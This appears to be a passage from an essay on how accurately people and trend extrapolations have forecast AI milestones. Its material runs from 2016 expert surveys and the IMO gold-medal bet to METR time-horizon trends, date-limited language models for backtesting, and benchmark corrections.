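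AI Impacts mostly described history rather than simulating past predictions. Korzekwa gives several reasons, including that other researchers can reuse a description and that nobody has to imagine what a past forecaster would have thought. He acknowledges that a simulated prediction might be more useful for forecasting. In the historical description, AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, but in a simulated prediction it moved the forecast date by thirteen years.

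The group's search for discontinuities favoured trends that seemed likely to contain them. This selection makes progress look less foreseeable, because extrapolating a trend doesn't predict jumps. Even so, only 32% of the trends contained a clear jump of more than a hundred years of progress, and the researchers treat that share as, at best, an upper limit for trends in general.

Their results also depend on the choice of curve. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was linear or exponential. But British warships had been growing faster than either curve, and on a curve that fits their growth, the *Great Eastern* was only about 11 to 13 years ahead.

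### How could a study avoid these problems?

A sounder study would take its cases from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as the developments that Roger Moore asked speech researchers about in 1997 or the 100 technology predictions from 1967 that Albright reviewed. It would have to follow up every item on the list, including those that now seem obscure or silly. An old list still reflects people's interests at the time, but its compilers could not have picked the items because they came true.

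For each item, the researchers would use only scores published by the forecast date. In speech recognition, for example, they could not use IBM's 2017 comparison to convert the 2004 error rate to the 2000 test. If nobody had measured human performance, they would need a range of plausible baselines.

They would also have to write down their rules before collecting the scores. For example, they might fit a straight line to ratings and a constant proportional decline to error rates, using the last ten years of data for both. They could test several sets of rules if they reported all the results. Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it, so a separate team could apply the rules to scores with the field names removed, though an expert might still recognise the ImageNet errors.

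The definition of arrival should also be fixed in advance, or the researchers could later decide whether a taxi service in Phoenix is enough or the car must be able to drive anywhere. Each forecast should give a range as well as a central date. Across many milestones, a forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the actual date about 80% of the time. Milestones not yet reached would count as censored, and the error of an overdue forecast would be recorded as at least the number of years it is overdue.

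Such a study would need many more cases than chess, Go, images and speech can provide. The small sample from chess and Go suggests that trend forecasts succeed 50% of the time and expert judgments 25%. If those are the true rates, researchers would need about 58 independent forecasts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

### Language models trained only on old text

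Language models offer another way to simulate a forecaster who does not know the outcome, but the training data of ordinary models includes text written after the event. Researchers call the resulting error lookahead bias or temporal leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that it can occur even if the question itself is not in the training data. For example, a model asked whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023 may reproduce the answer from later news. The paper separates questions settled before the end of a model's training data from those settled afterwards, and adjusts for differences in difficulty using information such as crowd forecasts from the time.

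Several groups have instead trained models from scratch on text from before a fixed date. *NoLBERT* (2025) uses only text from 1976 to 1995, so its data end before Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a series of twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The 2013 and 2014 cutoffs fall before the ImageNet crossing, AlphaGo and Microsoft's parity claim, so those two models would suit backtests of those milestones.

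These models are small, with 1.3 billion adjustable weights each, and a poor forecast from a weak model does not show that an event was unforeseeable. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, therefore treat the accuracy of their own date-limited models as a conservative lower bound. Date-limited models may be catching up, since *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports some that come within a few percentage points of leading open-weight models on standard tests.

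A training cutoff does not guarantee that a model knows nothing about later events. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931. An earlier version clearly knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the larger model knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training text through misdated documents or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Newer text-recognition software can also insert modern facts when it transcribes a page. Levine and colleagues also used current AI models to train talkie for conversation, which influenced its behaviour.

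Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to close more of these gaps. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishing details from their texts. When they trained the model to follow instructions, they allowed only responses whose words came from a pre-1913 source passage, apart from a short list of common function words.

They then tested several models on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, measuring the probability each model assigned to the text. Models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while the probabilities from the modern model Llama-3.1-8B changed much less over time. This is good evidence that the cutoffs work on average, but it can't rule out individual leaks, and a single sentence about Kasparov's defeat could spoil a backtest of chess forecasts.

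Talkie forecasts poorly even with its leaks. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its output describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. Neither talkie nor the 1913 model could help much with chess, Go, images or speech, because their training texts predate programmable electronic computers.

A model with a suitable training cutoff and no leaked later data would forecast without hindsight, but a researcher could still use hindsight to choose the question. For example, the researcher could ask the 2014 version of *DatedGPT* about Go and not about household robots, or give it the handicap games up to 2011 and leave out the later ones. Testing the model would therefore require the same fixed list of cases and the same rules set in advance as testing a human forecaster.

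## Do forecasts recorded in advance show the same pattern?

In the older cases, people who relied on judgment usually predicted that machines would reach human level later than they did, and people who extended past scores came closer. Anyone who checks those cases today already knows how they ended. Since 2016 several groups have published forecasts with fixed questions and deadlines, and many of the deadlines have passed.

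### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Of the 1,634 authors contacted from two leading machine-learning conferences, 352 responded. Each of 32 milestones was considered by at least 24 respondents. Some gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

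Levermore (2023) scored these answers in February 2023. To allow for the extra year in the definition, he tested the first five and a half years of each forecast. He judged that laboratories had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the respondents had expected about 9. The totals were close because forecasts that were too early offset forecasts that were too late.

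| Median forecast in 2016 | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5½ years | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Later | 24 | 6 | 18 |

The four forecasts that predicted dates that were too early were for beating the best players at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry as well as a shop employee. The six milestones in the second row that were reached earlier than forecast included writing simple Python programs and transcribing noisy, accented speech as well as a typical person. Respondents had expected each of the six to take ten years.

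Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all the milestones, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The respondents scored 0.21. Lengthening all their predicted times by a factor of 1.5 raised the score to 0.27, and shortening them by the same factor raised it to 0.29, so their general sense of pace was about right.

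It is harder to confirm that the forecasters knew which milestones would come sooner. Someone who gave every milestone the same 9-in-32 chance would have scored 0.22, almost as well as they did. Half of the milestones they expected early had arrived, compared with a quarter of the others, but a gap that wide would occur by chance about 19% of the time. Levermore's method lowers their measured accuracy somewhat, because he treated every probability between 10% and 50% as 10%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that several of the near-term dates had moved earlier when researchers answered similar questions in late 2019.

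### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best machine scores on four benchmarks. MATH contains competition math problems that are not multiple choice, while MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested the recognition of deliberately altered images and of actions in short videos. The forecasts came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first set of forecasts with the results.

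| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Altered images (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| Videos (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Google's language model Minerva reached 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the date the first forecasts were for. If the result had appeared a day later, the contest would have recorded a much smaller error for that year. Steinhardt had thought the forecasts for MATH too optimistic. He also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for its expectations for 2026, and Minerva's score was higher than about three-quarters of the range the group considered likely for that year.

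Researchers had only just released the MATH test in 2021, so there was no trend in scores to extend. A year later, a straight line through the two available scores would have reached almost 100% by June 2023, but the actual result was 69.6%. This time judgment did much better than the line. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes how Steinhardt listed possible improvements, such as larger models and better training on worked solutions, and estimated how much each might add. The result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected a slightly higher score. On MMLU the best score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did, while the MMLU result again fell far outside Hypermind's range.

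Steinhardt's success is based on two questions, and he had seen the previous year's forecasts fail. He also found gaps in his reasoning. For example, he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data.

### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued over whether AlphaGo broke the trend, looked for a future event they disagreed about. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. The terms, set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), required an AI built before the contest to win a gold medal under exam conditions between 2022 and 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

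Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money, and measured the winner's gain by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their two probabilities. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

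Yudkowsky had earlier spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which would have allowed five more months. Christiano addressed the confusion in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, saying he had meant a system built before the contest.

Other forecasters also thought a gold medal unlikely. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records on general forecasting questions) gave it a 2.3% chance and AI specialists 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The exception was the play-money prediction market, which stood at 58% in early 2022 until one trader bet it down to 40%.

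In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) noted that no AI had reached gold before the 2025 contest. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said that the company's model had two sessions of four and a half hours, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result, according to a comment under the terms of the bet.

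Yudkowsky won, although he had not called the event likely. A single surprise can't show that 8% was a poor estimate, since about one in twelve events given that probability should happen. But it adds to other evidence that forecasters underestimated machines in mathematics. In 2016, the researchers thought a machine would take 34 years, until about 2050, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students.

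The bet is weak evidence about trend lines, because Christiano wrote that there was "~no trend to extrapolate". A medal is also a noisy measure, because the problems change every year and some suit machines. One commenter who had helped judge a similar contest thought a specialised program might have earned gold on the 2015 problems without being able to solve harder ones in combinatorics.

### Panels and surveys since 2022

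The Olympiad question was one of 172 in the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. The table shows the average probability they gave to what happened on the four AI questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Rapid progress in language models lay behind all four of these surprises, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. But the same people overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million.

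The organisers compared participants' forecasts on the 38 settled questions with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours both rules, so the result is weaker evidence about sudden advances in AI.

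A later panel run by the same institute underestimated AI again. In November and December 2025, the institute asked panelists to forecast AI's best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

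The size of that jump is uncertain. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five while each of the best earlier models solved one. GPT-5.2's score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Still, a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more only about 5% of the time.

Forecasts from a survey about 2025 were more accurate. The survey had 421 respondents and ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). OpenAI announced its o3 model midway through the survey, and the starting scores below include o3 where it set the record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The last column converts each miss into time by assuming that scores rose steadily through the year.

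| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Timing of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | under 1 month late |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | under 1 month late |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 3 months late |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 5 months late |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 9 months early |

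The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high partly because respondents expected laboratories to concentrate on it and scores to keep rising quickly towards the maximum. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's main problem, but about 0.6% did. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, forecasting $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

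The group was not typical of experts. The organisers found most of them through social media and a newsletter on AI forecasting, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts covered only about a year. Those who expected such machines to arrive later made slightly more accurate forecasts than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

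### Extending METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a measure for which many people have extended a trend. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same ones. It then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β)

Here L is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as L increases. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

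In METR's 2025 fit, the horizon doubled every 207 days. The table extends that rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and had a horizon of 60 minutes. The last column shows how much later the trend would have reached the measured horizon.

| Model | Months after February 2025 | Trend | Measured | Trend late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 7 months |
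| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 3.2 hours | about 12 hours | 13 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13 | about 3.7 hours | at least 16 hours | at least 14 months |

The trend line underestimated progress from the start, and its error grew the further ahead it forecast. A line fitted to a shorter, more recent period would have been more accurate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, that rate predicts a time horizon of 9.4 hours by the release date of Claude Opus 4.6. The most recent data also gave the most accurate dates in speech recognition, but gave worse ones in Go.

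METR's revisions weaken the comparison. The 2025 fit used an earlier set of tasks, while the 60-minute starting point and the first two measurements in the table come from the January 2026 revision. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut reduces the trend's error by about two months, so most of the gap remains. METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so the last row gives only a minimum.

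Such revisions can move other forecasts too. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the forecasters switched to METR's new version. Other forecasts have moved later. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) gave a substantial chance of superhuman programming by 2027, but the following month Lifland revised the estimate to a later date. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

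A more basic difficulty is that the time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, but no task length is a natural mark of human level. A forecaster has to decide which length matters. The next table extends both doubling rates from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026.

| Task length chosen as the target | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | early 2027 | July 2026 |
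| One working month (167 hours) | April 2028 | January 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | April 2030 | November 2027 |

The required success rate also matters. Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80%. At one doubling every 207 days, that difference equals about 16 months of progress.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the 80% horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR published the Mythos result on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel also gave median dates for an 80% horizon of eight hours: 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters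 and 2037 for the public. Even if the horizon doubled only every 207 days from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in February 2027. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for this measure, and at that pace it would reach eight hours in late October 2026.

METR's measure combines many tasks, which is an advantage for extrapolation. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, a 2024 paper by David Owen of Epoch AI, tested extrapolations from smaller language models to models trained with ten times as much computation. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a large collection of tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. A forecast of when AI will reach one particular skill should therefore have a much wider range of dates.

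### Corrected tests and different harnesses

Even a precise score may not give a precise crossing date, because researchers sometimes correct a test while models are improving on it. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, had 50 problems when it opened in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

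A line from 5% to 97.6% therefore joins scores on two different tests. The corrections cannot explain most of the rise, but they matter near the top. If the answer key were wrong for one problem in ten, a system that solved everything correctly would score about 90% and never reach a forecaster's threshold of 95%. When Epoch AI declared that models had "saturated" the tier, it meant that no unsolved problems remained, which is different from matching a measured human score.

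A model's harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and manages its memory, can matter more than the test. Readers of Steinhardt's second review had already argued about a similar question in 2023, when GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH with the help of a program that ran code. One objected that the people who provided the human scores had not been allowed calculators.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, has a clear human baseline because people can solve every one. The best model scored 0.5% around its release in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in about May 2027. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. A straight line through the two latest scores reaches 100% in late October 2026.

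On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, as it explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), while OpenAI says that the model "saturates" the test. The crossing date is 3 September 2026 by OpenAI's standard, but the best machine was still 37 points short by the foundation's.
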